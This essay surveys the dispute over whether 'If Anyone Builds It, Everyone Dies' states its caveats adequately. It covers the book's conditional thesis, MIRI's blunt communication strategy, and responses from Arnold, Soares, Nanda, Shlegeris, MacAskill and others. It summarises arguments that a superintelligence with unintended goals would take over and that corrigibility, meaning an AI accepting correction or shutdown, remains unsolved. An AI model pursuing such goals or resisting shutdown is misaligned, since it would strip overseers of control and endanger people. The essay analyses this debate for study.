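# The dispute over caveats in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

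## What the book claims and which caveats are in dispute

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of building machines far more intelligent than people. Little, Brown and Company published it in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a machine, if built with anything like today's methods, would kill every human being, and they want governments to stop everyone from building one. Many reviewers disagreed. Readers who share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry have a narrower dispute, over whether the book has the caveats it needs and whether they appear where an ordinary reader will see them. A caveat is any qualification of a claim: a condition on it, a probability, an assumption it rests on, or a statement of how well supported it is.

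Yudkowsky has worked on the subject for more than twenty years. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose president is Soares, formerly of Microsoft and Google. Both men work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The "it" of the title is superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at every cognitive task, and not the chatbots of 2025. The book's definition is slightly looser. Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), quotes the book as describing a machine that exceeds every human "at almost every mental task".

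AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives a neutral account of the book's argument. Engineers don't design the inside of an AI system. They begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each one to make the right output more probable. The resulting system works, but nobody can tell from the weights why it behaves as it does. Training a system to succeed at tasks also gives it something like a drive to succeed, and the goals it ends up with need not be the ones its trainers had in mind. Evolution similarly selected people for survival and reproduction, yet people invented calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with strange goals would want the resources people live on, and it would win any conflict over them. Its builders would get only one try, because they could test their methods beforehand only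 on systems too weak to kill everyone.

### The title and the thesis sentence

The title contains one condition, "if anyone builds it", and the American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, adds no others. The British subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, at least presents the book as one side's case. Yudkowsky and Soares state their full claim in the introduction. It is in bold and has its own paragraph, according to a critical forum post, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That makes it hard for readers of the book to miss, though people who see only the cover won't know it exists.

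The book's thesis sentence begins "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence". This wording makes no exception for a careful laboratory or a friendly government. The condition is met once the superintelligence is built, even if nobody releases or misuses it.

The claim also has two conditions that the title omits. The machine must be built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Techniques are what engineers do, above all growing a system by training it, while understanding is what researchers know about why the system behaves as it does. Read literally, the claim covers only machines that meet both conditions, so an advance in either techniques or understanding could take a project outside it. The advance would have to be large, because "anything remotely like" includes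 even a loose resemblance to what exists today.

The sentence ends "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". There is no "probably" in it and no time limit, so death might follow in a week or in a century. (Whether a hostile AI might leave some people alive is a separate question, which the authors take up in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, where they call such survival "a narrow and unlikely outcome".)

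The sentence as a whole is a conditional, like "if you drink that, you will die". A person can assert that with complete confidence and have no view on whether anybody will drink. The sentence gives no date for superintelligence and does not imply that it will ever arrive. The "if" in the title is deliberate, as AI Frontiers notes, and the last part of the book is about how to keep anyone from building superintelligence.

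Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares make a second claim, which needs its own evidence. Kraus quotes their forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", which they base on AI companies' plans and profit motives, the prospect of AI systems automating AI research, and the absence of any physical law against it. A reader who combines this forecast with the thesis sentence will conclude that everyone is going to die, a claim that is not in the thesis sentence. Yudkowsky is partly responsible for this confusion, because he declared survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post that was only ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

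Immediately after the thesis sentence, Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating. They call the claim "the most direct extrapolation" from the knowledge, evidence and "institutional conduct" around AI today, and add that the "default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless". "Default" is softer than "will" because it describes what happens if nobody intervenes. But the hope they offer is that people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence, not that someone might build it under present methods and survive.

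### Earlier and parallel wordings

The reference to present methods is older than the book. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide stop to large AI training runs, backed if necessary by air strikes on data centres. In a later clarification, he summarised the article as a warning that a powerful enough AI, whoever built it, would kill everyone "under anything remotely like present conditions". This is almost the book's phrasing, but "present conditions" is broader. It can include laws, company policies and the race between laboratories as well as the state of the science, so a strict new inspection regime might count as a change of conditions. Under the book's wording, such a regime would count only if it also changed the techniques or the understanding of AI.

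MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position that its staff have since revised, comes closer to the book's thesis. It calls human extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything close to the field's current technical understanding or methods. This includes both parts of the book's condition, but the conclusion is weaker, because an expected outcome might not happen. The steps of the argument are hedged as well, with superintelligence "very likely" to pursue goals and "very likely" to pursue the wrong ones. The same page does use an unhedged "will" for the "unprecedented catastrophe" that MIRI's researchers foresee if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Still, MIRI had a more hedged version of the claim than the book's thesis sentence, and the difference looks more like a choice of wording than a difference of belief.

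### Easy calls and hard calls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts the outcome confidently but leaves most of the steps leading to it uncertain. The introduction defends this combination by dividing predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Quirk quotes the passage in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly friendly review. Nobody can predict a lottery's winning numbers or how a given buyer will choose a ticket, but that uncertainty supports a strong prediction that the ticket will lose. Similarly, it is a "near-certain prediction" that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can compute the path of each molecule. On this view, skilled forecasting consists of finding the features of the future that are easy calls.

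*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the question-and-answer supplement on the book's website, says that its writers cannot predict when superintelligence will arrive. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1939 could warn the American government about nuclear weapons but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. It also shows how much forecasts have shifted. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. MIRI gives only a wide range. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

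The book counts extinction, by contrast, among its "easy calls." Quirk searched the book for the phrase and listed twelve examples. Some are illustrations, such as the prediction that the chess program Stockfish will beat you. About half are steps or conclusions in the book's argument, including the claims that artificial minds will exceed human minds, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it will not dutifully serve the people who made it. Quirk accepts the first two claims but is less persuaded of the third. He also objects that the physics comparison suggests almost as much confidence as we have in natural laws.

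He has a point. The ice cube and lottery ticket examples show that a forecaster can be ignorant of the details and still rightly sure of the result, but not that superintelligence is such a case. We can be sure about the lottery ticket because we can count the possible draws, about the ice cube because we know thermodynamics, and about Stockfish because it has a long record of games. Nobody has observed a superintelligence. Whether extinction is also an "easy call" depends on the chapters that follow, and the label is best read as a report of how strong Yudkowsky and Soares think those chapters are.

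### Four kinds of caveat

The condition about techniques and understanding is the caveat most firmly stated in the printed book. It is not on the cover, and publishers and reviewers have often dropped it when shortening the claim, but it appears in the introduction and again in the chapters. In "A Cursed Problem", the chapter on why alignment is hard, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill", as Kraus quotes them. They do not hold that alignment is impossible. In the supplement, in a note to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they grant that with enough understanding of intelligence it "should eventually be possible" to build an AI that is motivated to do what people mean. Readers dispute how much the condition excludes, and whether a title without it misleads.

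A second group of complaints is about probability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* (2025), restates the title with the condition written in, says he would put "probably" before "dies", and otherwise agrees. Neither the cover nor the thesis sentence includes such a word or a percentage. The chapters express degrees of confidence in words, as in the description of humanity's defeat by a superintelligence as "a very easy call". The final chapter has the closest thing to an admission that this confidence could be mistaken, in the story of the flight attendant Vesna Vulović. Her plane broke up in the air in 1972, and she lived, though anyone would have made the easy call that she would die. Her story serves as a caveat, although Quirk reports that the book offers it as a ray of hope.

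Outside the book, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, according to Kraus. This is a p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though people differ on exactly what the number covers. It differs from the probability of the thesis sentence because it also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the thesis sentence and thinks governments have a 50 percent chance of stopping the builders would have a p(doom) of about 48 percent.

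Other critics suspect that the argument rests on an unstated assumption about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A "fast" takeoff lasts days to months and a "slow" one lasts years. The cover and the thesis sentence don't mention takeoff speed. But the chapters describe an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build smarter AI systems, and a reader could easily conclude that the whole argument depends on it. The authors deny this in a supplement page to chapter 1, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. They write that a fast takeoff is "decently likely", but that the argument needs only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people, at whatever pace. The story in the middle of the book, about an AI named Sable that takes over the world, fits the denial fairly well, since in Mowshowitz's reading the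 explosion comes only after humans have lost control. Kraus is unconvinced. The authors expect alignment methods that worked on weak systems to fail suddenly on strong ones, and he thinks this expectation may assume a sharp jump in capability.

The remaining kind of caveat concerns how well supported a claim is. This differs from a probability, since a doctor may base a 90 percent chance of recovery on a thousand similar cases or on a hunch. In the introduction, "the most direct extrapolation" is a strong statement of support. The authors are more modest about particulars in the chapters. They present the Sable story as one possible course of events, and *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, observes that they take pains to keep readers from treating it as a forecast. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they say their "best guess" is that a superintelligence would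 attack with technology nobody had thought possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less forthcoming in print about the main claim. They rely heavily on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and Kraus points out that they acknowledge in the online supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier. MIRI's communications team assembled the supplement for details that "weren't essential to the book", and on its opening page, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wrote the book "to stand on its own". By their own standard, the book should contain everything the core argument needs. Leaving that acknowledgment out of the book is therefore questionable, because someone who reads only the book cannot tell that Yudkowsky and Soares chose among comparisons.

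## The case for stating the claim bluntly

Few of the book's defenders deny that its title leaves things out. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares believe what they put on the cover, that most of the missing qualifications would not change what anyone should do, and that softer warnings had already failed.

The fullest defence is *The title is reasonable*, which Raymond Arnold published on 20 September 2025, the month the book came out. Arnold posts as Raemon on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate. He thinks the book's title is probably true, though he is less confident of it than Yudkowsky and Soares. He wrote because he was annoyed with people who shared much of the worry but treated the title as a breach of the community's standards for honest discussion. By his account, they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated, that the pair are overconfident enough to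 damage everyone else's credibility, and that their extreme version of the view will crowd out more careful ones.

### Arnold's answers to the complaints

Arnold treats the charge of exaggeration as a charge of dishonesty, since to exaggerate is to claim more than you believe. He flatly rejects it because Yudkowsky and Soares have written much the same thing for years and, in his view, "just literally believe the title". The record supports him. One of the two told a newspaper columnist that he has a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, so he is hardly hiding a milder private opinion.

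Sincere people can still mislead listeners who take their words more literally than they meant them. In a passage of the online supplement that Arnold quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They mean it as someone would mean "Don't drink that! You'll die!" to a friend lifting a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, perhaps leaving him paralysed, but nobody would mention that possibility in the warning. Taken literally, then, the title goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, though by their own account only slightly. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligence kills everyone than that it keeps people alive.

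On overconfidence, Arnold separates being wrong from being at fault. He agrees that people should answer for a big media campaign built on an obvious mistake, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares have made one. He imagines a 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all". He thinks its claim would have been false, because nuclear war probably would not cause extinction, but he would not have called the book unreasonable, especially if it had added that civilisation would be in ruins even if its models of nuclear winter were wrong. He thinks it would have been useful to correct those models but pedantic to scold anyone over the title.

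The comparison is a fair defence of the authors' conduct. It answers the other half of the complaint, about credibility, less well, because readers who learned that the 1950s title was false might have discounted the rest of the book too, even if the mistake was honest. Arnold offers only impressions on this point. The number of endorsements from national security figures surprised him. He also showed the book's website to a friend who lives near Washington and had worked for something like a think tank. He expected the friend to find it embarrassing, but the friend looked worried.

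Arnold also likes that Yudkowsky and Soares often give several separate reasons for a conclusion, so a reader who rejects three of them still has to deal with the fourth. For example, they doubt that an AI would keep people as pets, but they add that people keep dogs rather than wolves, and ask the reader to imagine humans being transformed in a similar way. In live conversation, by contrast, Arnold finds that Yudkowsky often sounds as if he were talking to idiots.

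Arnold has most sympathy for the complaint that blunt claims crowd out careful ones. He accepts that public debate favours sensational claims, but he thinks it also favours the comfortable view that nothing much needs to change. His remedy is for people with more careful views to publish them. He would welcome someone arguing in public that everyone probably dies but that it is hard to know. After a commenter objected, he added a footnote conceding that careful writers are at a disadvantage, though he does not think it is large enough that they should give up. This is a large concession, because the people complaining already knew that careful views exist and were worried that nobody would hear them.

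Arnold thinks a different title might have been better. He suggests something like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", though he admits that doesn't quite work, and he sees the appeal of a title that everyone worried about AI could support. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Arnold's post, said he was willing to support the cause without agreeing with every claim attached to it, but the title made it hard to recommend the book without also affirming that everyone dies. He therefore shortens it to "IABI", leaving out the last two words. Nesov also objected to Arnold's closing plea that sympathetic readers not "awkwardly distance" themselves from the book over small points, arguing that small disagreements add up and people should keep track of them. Arnold replied that he had written that paragraph at five in the morning and wasn't satisfied with it.

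### When a warning can leave out a caveat

Soares has explained why he leaves out some caveats, including one about a speculation popular on LessWrong, that an AI might record people's brains before killing them and sell the recordings to aliens who would revive them. In a forum debate before the book appeared, he said he was often happy to mention this possibility but did not accept that he must always do so. He compared the demand to requiring anyone who recommends seatbelts to add an exception for "anthropic immortality", the idea that nobody can ever really experience death. That exception might conceivably be true, but it does not belong in ordinary advice about car crashes.

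In the comments on Arnold's post, he also wrote that he is willing to count many strange outcomes as death when he speaks to a general audience. These include the sale of backups to aliens and an AI changing people as much as breeders changed wolves into dogs. He thinks this is especially fair under "extreme length constraints (like a book title)", and he expects that a caveat about aliens would confuse and frustrate most people.

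Together, these remarks amount to a rule that a speaker may omit an exception if it is very unlikely, it would make little difference to what the listener should do, and explaining it would take too much room or cause too much confusion. Most people follow a rule like this whenever they warn someone.

The rule works well enough for the sale of brain recordings to aliens, but it is harder to apply to the less exotic possibility that some people go on living. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Soares that their disagreement was not about the definition of death. He expects that in most cases where AI systems take over, some humans would stay alive in the normal sense of the word. He still considers a takeover extremely bad, expects it to kill most people, and agrees that the survival of a few has little bearing on what to do. Soares can honestly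 use the title because he thinks survival is far less likely, but Greenblatt could not, because he thinks the omitted exception is the likelier outcome. A speaker can therefore follow the rule by being candid about his own beliefs and still leave the audience poorly informed about a disputed question.

The case for bluntness is weaker when it comes to omitting the condition that superintelligence is built with something like current techniques and understanding. Many critics think AI methods may well have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, in which case the claim might not apply. The condition also affects what people should do, because someone who expects the science to improve might prefer funding research to demanding a halt. Lack of space is the only good reason to leave the condition off the cover, but it is an adequate reason for a title, and Yudkowsky and Soares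 do state the condition in the introduction.

The missing "probably" is a closer case. It is a single word, so length can't justify leaving it out. A better defence is that it would understate the authors' confidence. Many readers would take "everyone probably dies" to mean something like 70 percent, and Yudkowsky and Soares are much surer than that. "Almost certainly" would be accurate, if clumsy on a cover. The comparison with poison has limits, though. The person shouting has a second or two, and his friend can check the label afterwards. The authors had a whole book, and a lay reader has little to go on except the arguments and how sure the authors sound. Their statement that the title does not express complete certainty is one short sentence and would have fitted easily into the introduction.

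The rule doesn't help with an omission that Arnold himself calls a mistake. The book leaves out MIRI's workshops on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in the supplement. The mathematicians who took part included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. Arnold thinks the book should at least have mentioned this, because readers will want to know why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident, and years of failed attempts are part of the answer. Readers would also have learned that this part of the evidence comes from a small effort, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that humanity has put far less work into the problem than into string theory.

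### MIRI's policy of plain speaking

The book follows a strategy that MIRI adopted well before publication. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, announced that work on policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but policymakers had begun to discuss extinction more often and more intelligently since the release of ChatGPT, which gave him "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act.

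Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, explained the approach in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (May 2024). The objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, to stay inside the Overton window (the range of opinions that politicians regard as respectable), and not to lose credibility by seeming weird. She thought the advice was well meant but rejected it, writing, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it".

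Duleba gave three reasons. First, plenty of other organisations were already building coalitions and making compromises, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public, so somebody needed to state it in full. Second, audiences know when someone is trying to manipulate them with a political message. Third, and probably most important in her view, MIRI wanted measures so drastic that only the full message would move anyone to take them. This third reason applies mainly to people who share MIRI's goal. An advocate who wants only stricter safety tests can rely on a more modest claim about the danger.

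Speaking bluntly doesn't require leaving out a probability. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI wrote that without an international suspension of frontier research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely". That statement is very blunt, and it includes a degree of confidence. MIRI's policy of plain speaking explains why it doesn't pretend to be less worried than it is, but not why the thesis sentence uses "will".

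Duleba planned "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the nuance that MIRI would "need to refrain from including" in the book. MIRI published this plan sixteen months before the book, so nobody can fairly accuse it of concealing the arrangement. But the plan is somewhat at odds with a promise to give people the full, unvarnished message. A defender can rightly reply that shortening an argument is different from softening it, but the readers who complain about missing caveats are complaining about the shortening.

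Duleba also wrote that MIRI wanted to keep talking to very technical audiences because only they could hold it to a high standard, and she thought MIRI was very likely making some mistakes. On that view, long arguments on LessWrong about the wording of a title are scrutiny that MIRI had asked for.

As Arnold understands it, Yudkowsky and Soares adopted the policy after spending about eight years deliberately toning down what they said, because others in the movement had told them they were bad at public relations. In their view, the result was that OpenAI co-opted effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of AI safety, and started a race that made the world far more dangerous. They concluded that cooperation had failed and went back to saying what they thought. If Arnold is right, the quiet period was over by 2022, when Yudkowsky declared survival unattainable.

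Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for thirteen years, describes some of the same history. Speaking for himself in 2026, he blames a culture of "caginess, soft-pedaling, and trying-to-sound-reassuringly-mundane" for damaging the public discussion of AI risk. He says that when MIRI people privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, others told them it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk, because Demis Hassabis of the rival company DeepMind was untrustworthy. Bensinger recalls another kind of caution at MIRI, a constant worry about saying anything that might help people build powerful AI sooner.

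This history explains why Yudkowsky and Soares no longer take advice about tone, but it is weaker evidence that bluntness works. The race did begin while they were holding back, but nobody knows whether louder warnings would have prevented it, and such warnings might have made it worse. As Bensinger points out, OpenAI looked like progress partly because the people running it were themselves "vocally alarmed" about the danger, yet their alarm did not stop them from building it.

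### The experience Soares offers as evidence

Soares made the practical case a few months before the book's publication, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged people who worry about AI to say what they believe, "loudly and often", particularly if they work in policy. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and come to see it as shameful too. He defined courage as naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. He accepted that people who come across as arrogant and overconfident can cause a backlash.

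Soares tells a story about a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about AI systems improving themselves until a superintelligence wiped out humanity, and thought this could start within three years. The story illustrates how timid advocates can be, but it can't show that bluntness persuades, because the official held this opinion before anyone at the table had said anything blunt.

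The advance praise for the book is better evidence, and Soares is unusually open about how he gathered it. Few very famous people replied to his unsolicited emails. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book in private. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also did well with prominent people he could reach through a friend of a friend, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost all of them reacted with something between agreement that people should discuss the issue and outright shock, and most gave a solid endorsement.

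Five out of seven is impressive for a book with this title, even allowing for the small number. But a person can call a book important, or say that people should be discussing it, without accepting that everyone will die. Nobody showed a second group a version with more caveats, so we don't know whether the same people would have liked that version less or more.

Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised some of its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A friend who helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that Soares's advice was dead wrong. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a burden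 on a normal industry, and thought the extinction warning had never reached them. If people really believed everyone was going to die, he asked, why would they propose annual reports? He acknowledges that the episode fits both theories and so doesn't show which is right. His friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate, but was still unsure that a bolder bill would have done better.

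Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, pressed Soares on this in the comments. He thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, one focused on extinction. He recalled expecting such a bill to have a worse chance of passing but a better effect on the conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have coloured his memory. Shlegeris also attributed the new openness in Washington almost entirely to progress in AI itself. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023 and that blunt speakers deserved some of the credit. Because AI was improving quickly over the same period, the effects of the two causes can't be separated using anecdotes from meetings.

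Shlegeris's most useful objection was that the dinner showed which worries go over well with officials, but gave little evidence about how a speaker should express them. This matters to the dispute over caveats because Soares's own examples of courageous speech often contain them. One example, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," is alarming, but it is also a probability claim that the speaker labels as his own estimate. Soares condemns people who privately think the danger is large but talk about "tail risks" or steer the conversation to terrorists. He wants people to lead with the recklessness of the whole enterprise rather than dwell on whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent. An author could follow that advice and still put "almost certainly" in the thesis sentence.

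### Soares's complaint about his critics

Soares also thinks his critics have their priorities backwards. Arnold quotes a post in which Soares lists things he finds weird. One is that a person can say the technology he is building has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if somebody stopped him and all his competitors. Another is that AI researchers call Soares "overconfident" when they could be saying that all this has to stop. He adds that they could say so without resigning, and that it wouldn't be hypocritical if they believed they were more careful than the next company. In the comments under Arnold's essay, he wrote more sharply that he was sad to see people refuse to promote the book because it did not do justice to their unpublished schemes for setting AIs against one another or their theories about trade with aliens.

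Shlegeris answered that he knew of nobody who had said this. Greenblatt said he was reluctant because he was unsure whether making Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent as representatives of the cause would help, and that his reluctance had little to do with the book's contents.

Drake Thomas gave the most direct explanation, writing that he complains about opinions that seem to him importantly wrong, and that these vary with his audience. On LessWrong, nearly everyone agrees that it would be nice if the world stopped building ever stronger AI, so he doesn't repeat this any more than he repeats that two and two make four. He argues there about whether the less dignified plans might work. Among people who simply think AI is cool, he argues that it is insanely dangerous. He conceded that Soares has a good case about writing for a broad audience, and that even on a forum people should briefly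 signal what they agree on. Arnold accepted this and said he had no such complaint about Thomas.

A commenter on *A case for courage* puts the risk nearer 25 percent. At that level, he wrote, a coalition to stop AI could make things much worse in many possible futures, so he can't honestly declare that "this is ridiculous and should stop" without being more specific about what he would want from the coalition. He compared such a declaration to Iranian leftists' confident demand for an end to the Shah's regime. Another participant remarked that people with such reservations often don't mention that they would want to stop if they could. The commenter agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake, and said he was now trying to state more consistently that he wished people wouldn't build the technology, which is close to what Soares had asked for.

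Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems at Google DeepMind, is the sort of critic Soares has in mind. Commenting on Arnold's post, he called Yudkowsky and Soares "unreasonably overconfident" and worried that many readers would rightly be put off by a claim so hard to justify, when a much weaker one would support many of the same practical steps. He also said that they had not seriously breached the standards of honest reasoning, that they were acting reasonably given their beliefs, and that the book was probably still doing more good than harm, but he did not add that the world should stop.

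## The case for showing more uncertainty

Critics who wanted the book to express more doubt fall into two groups. Some, like Nanda, take the danger very seriously and wish Yudkowsky and Soares had made a claim that is easier to defend. Others think the whole argument is baseless and that its confident tone hides a lack of evidence. Adding "probably" to the thesis sentence would partly satisfy the first group but would do nothing for the second.

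### Critics who share the worry

Nanda took Yudkowsky and Soares to be defending a probability of death above 98 percent. He thinks a claim of more than 20 percent is easy to defend and would support many of the same conclusions. Defending 98 percent requires ruling out almost every way things might go well, which Nanda thinks is incredibly hard for something so complex and poorly understood. An opponent needs to show only a more than 2 percent chance that at least one of a few objections is right. Nanda objected, for example, to the premise that most minds an AI might end up with would not care about people. He said that language models are weird, but that human concepts clearly play a large part in them.

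Arnold replied that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this premise and don't just assume it. He also thought that Nanda, who had not finished the book, was reacting to its air of confidence more than to its reasoning. This reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Nanda's point that a good argument can still leave more than 2 percent of doubt. Nanda's prediction that thoughtful readers will reject the book is less secure. Experiments on trust can test factual claims like this, but he offered no evidence for it.

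Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, rejected Arnold's remedy of publishing more careful views. "Lol no," he wrote. "What's the point of that?" He thought the debate favoured sensational claims, so a careful correction would reach few of the people who had absorbed the original. He said he had learned this on LessWrong, and that the general public was worse. He could have listed the mistakes in Arnold's own essay, but he expected that to change nothing because the list would contain no one-sentence takedowns fit for Twitter. If he is right, writers who leave out their doubts can't count on other people to supply them later.

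One participant found this too gloomy and pointed to a long reply to Yudkowsky by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which seemed to have changed some minds. Another counted about five people in the field who might have done real damage by being sensational, and a couple of hundred who had done damage by not wanting to sound weird. A third rightly called that a change of subject. Even if timidity has done more harm overall, the book's readers may still never see the replies to it. Shah allowed that someone could defend the book on grounds other than the quality of group reasoning.

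Shlegeris likes the book, which makes him a more awkward critic for its defenders. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he calls its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He would happily recommend it to lay readers, though he might tell them to skip the third part, on what to do about the danger. But he is not persuaded of the thesis, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave out crucial counterarguments. He found the objections they answer mostly naive, and says they leave most of the ones he sees on Twitter unanswered.

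The omission Shlegeris minds most is how the world may change before superintelligence arrives, which may be decades away. By then people may have lived with powerful AI for some time, and researchers will be much more used to seeing it do unintended things with noticeably bad consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that such changes won't affect the outcome. Shlegeris disagrees, but his complaint about the presentation holds whoever is right. He found almost nothing in the book about the changes or the reasons for discounting them, so readers don't learn that the conclusion depends on discounting them. He also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of sliding between the claim with its condition and the claim without it, and getting from the first to the second requires the same assumption that the changes won't matter.

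Shlegeris would have been "entirely on board" with the weaker claim that humanity's survival is quite uncertain, that there are reasons for hope but none is airtight, and that many of them require every company with dangerous models to apply safety measures competently. He would also have accepted that society should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers and is not on course to get it. This message is still alarming, but it leaves room for the hopes he thinks people should work on.

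Some commenters thought Shlegeris was asking too much. He had conceded that the most thoughtful plans for getting AI systems to do alignment research were mostly unpublished, and one commenter said nobody could expect a popular book to answer them. The commenter compared such a plan to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Shlegeris told another commenter that "we might be okay" is an objection to the claim that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, though not to the claim that it might. He said a description of the risk is missing a crucial part if it leaves out the possibility that we will be okay.

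Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, posted a short negative review on X. As Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he praised the authors for saying plainly what they believe and for the quality of their analogies. But he thought their comparisons with evolution were poor arguments, and he called the fiction and parables a distraction. In a passage that Bensinger quotes in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he also wrote that the proposed ban "distracts from the suite of concrete technical and governance agendas" that people could be carrying out.

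His objection to the book's certainty is clearer in a comment he left on Bensinger's reply. He was disappointed mainly because the book was a chance to give the strongest version of the case, and its arguments were worse than he expected. He also feared that readers would come away with a bad picture of what to do. He would not have feared this if the book had said that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and that the world should try many helpful measures at once, including ways to slow AI down. He thinks people might instead neglect the easier measures or accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so tightly that a human group could seize power. They might also give up because they decide that a decades-long ban will never happen.

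MacAskill illustrated this with a 2024 conversation with someone rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety. This person took the danger very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea and were annoyed to keep hearing. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was a big reason, but this is only one person's reaction. It also concerns an unpopular proposal more than a missing caveat, since the person might have been just as annoyed by a call to stop AI that gave a modest probability of catastrophe. MacAskill says that fear of causing defeatism is no reason to mislead people about one's views, and he is undecided on whether the authors' campaign does more good than harm.

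### The charge that nobody can test the claim

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that the book offers only "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The reviewer also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. Because they define it as predicting and steering the world, the reviewer says, anything intelligent enough is by definition trying to reshape the world. The reviewer counters that an economist can understand markets without directing them. This is a good reason not to rest the case on the definition, but companies do train AI systems to pursue tasks, however intelligence is defined.

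Reason's reviewer thinks the authors believe that research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. Zach Robinson, who leads the Centre for Effective Altruism and shares some of the worry, also complained that they present doom as a foregone conclusion. Mowshowitz objects that the book's prediction is conditional, though the authors' separate forecast that superintelligence is coming makes the misreading understandable. But the reviewer's standard of evidence applies to confident claims in both directions, including the headline "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You", which is as flat a prediction as the book's title. If nobody has good evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, we should be unsure.

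Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open the essay by saying that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They have an obvious stake in the question, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The thesis sentence meets this standard in principle, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived. Even then, a defender could say that the deaths were still to come, because the sentence has no deadline. But nobody can make the observation before a superintelligence is built, and if the sentence is true, nobody will survive to record the result.

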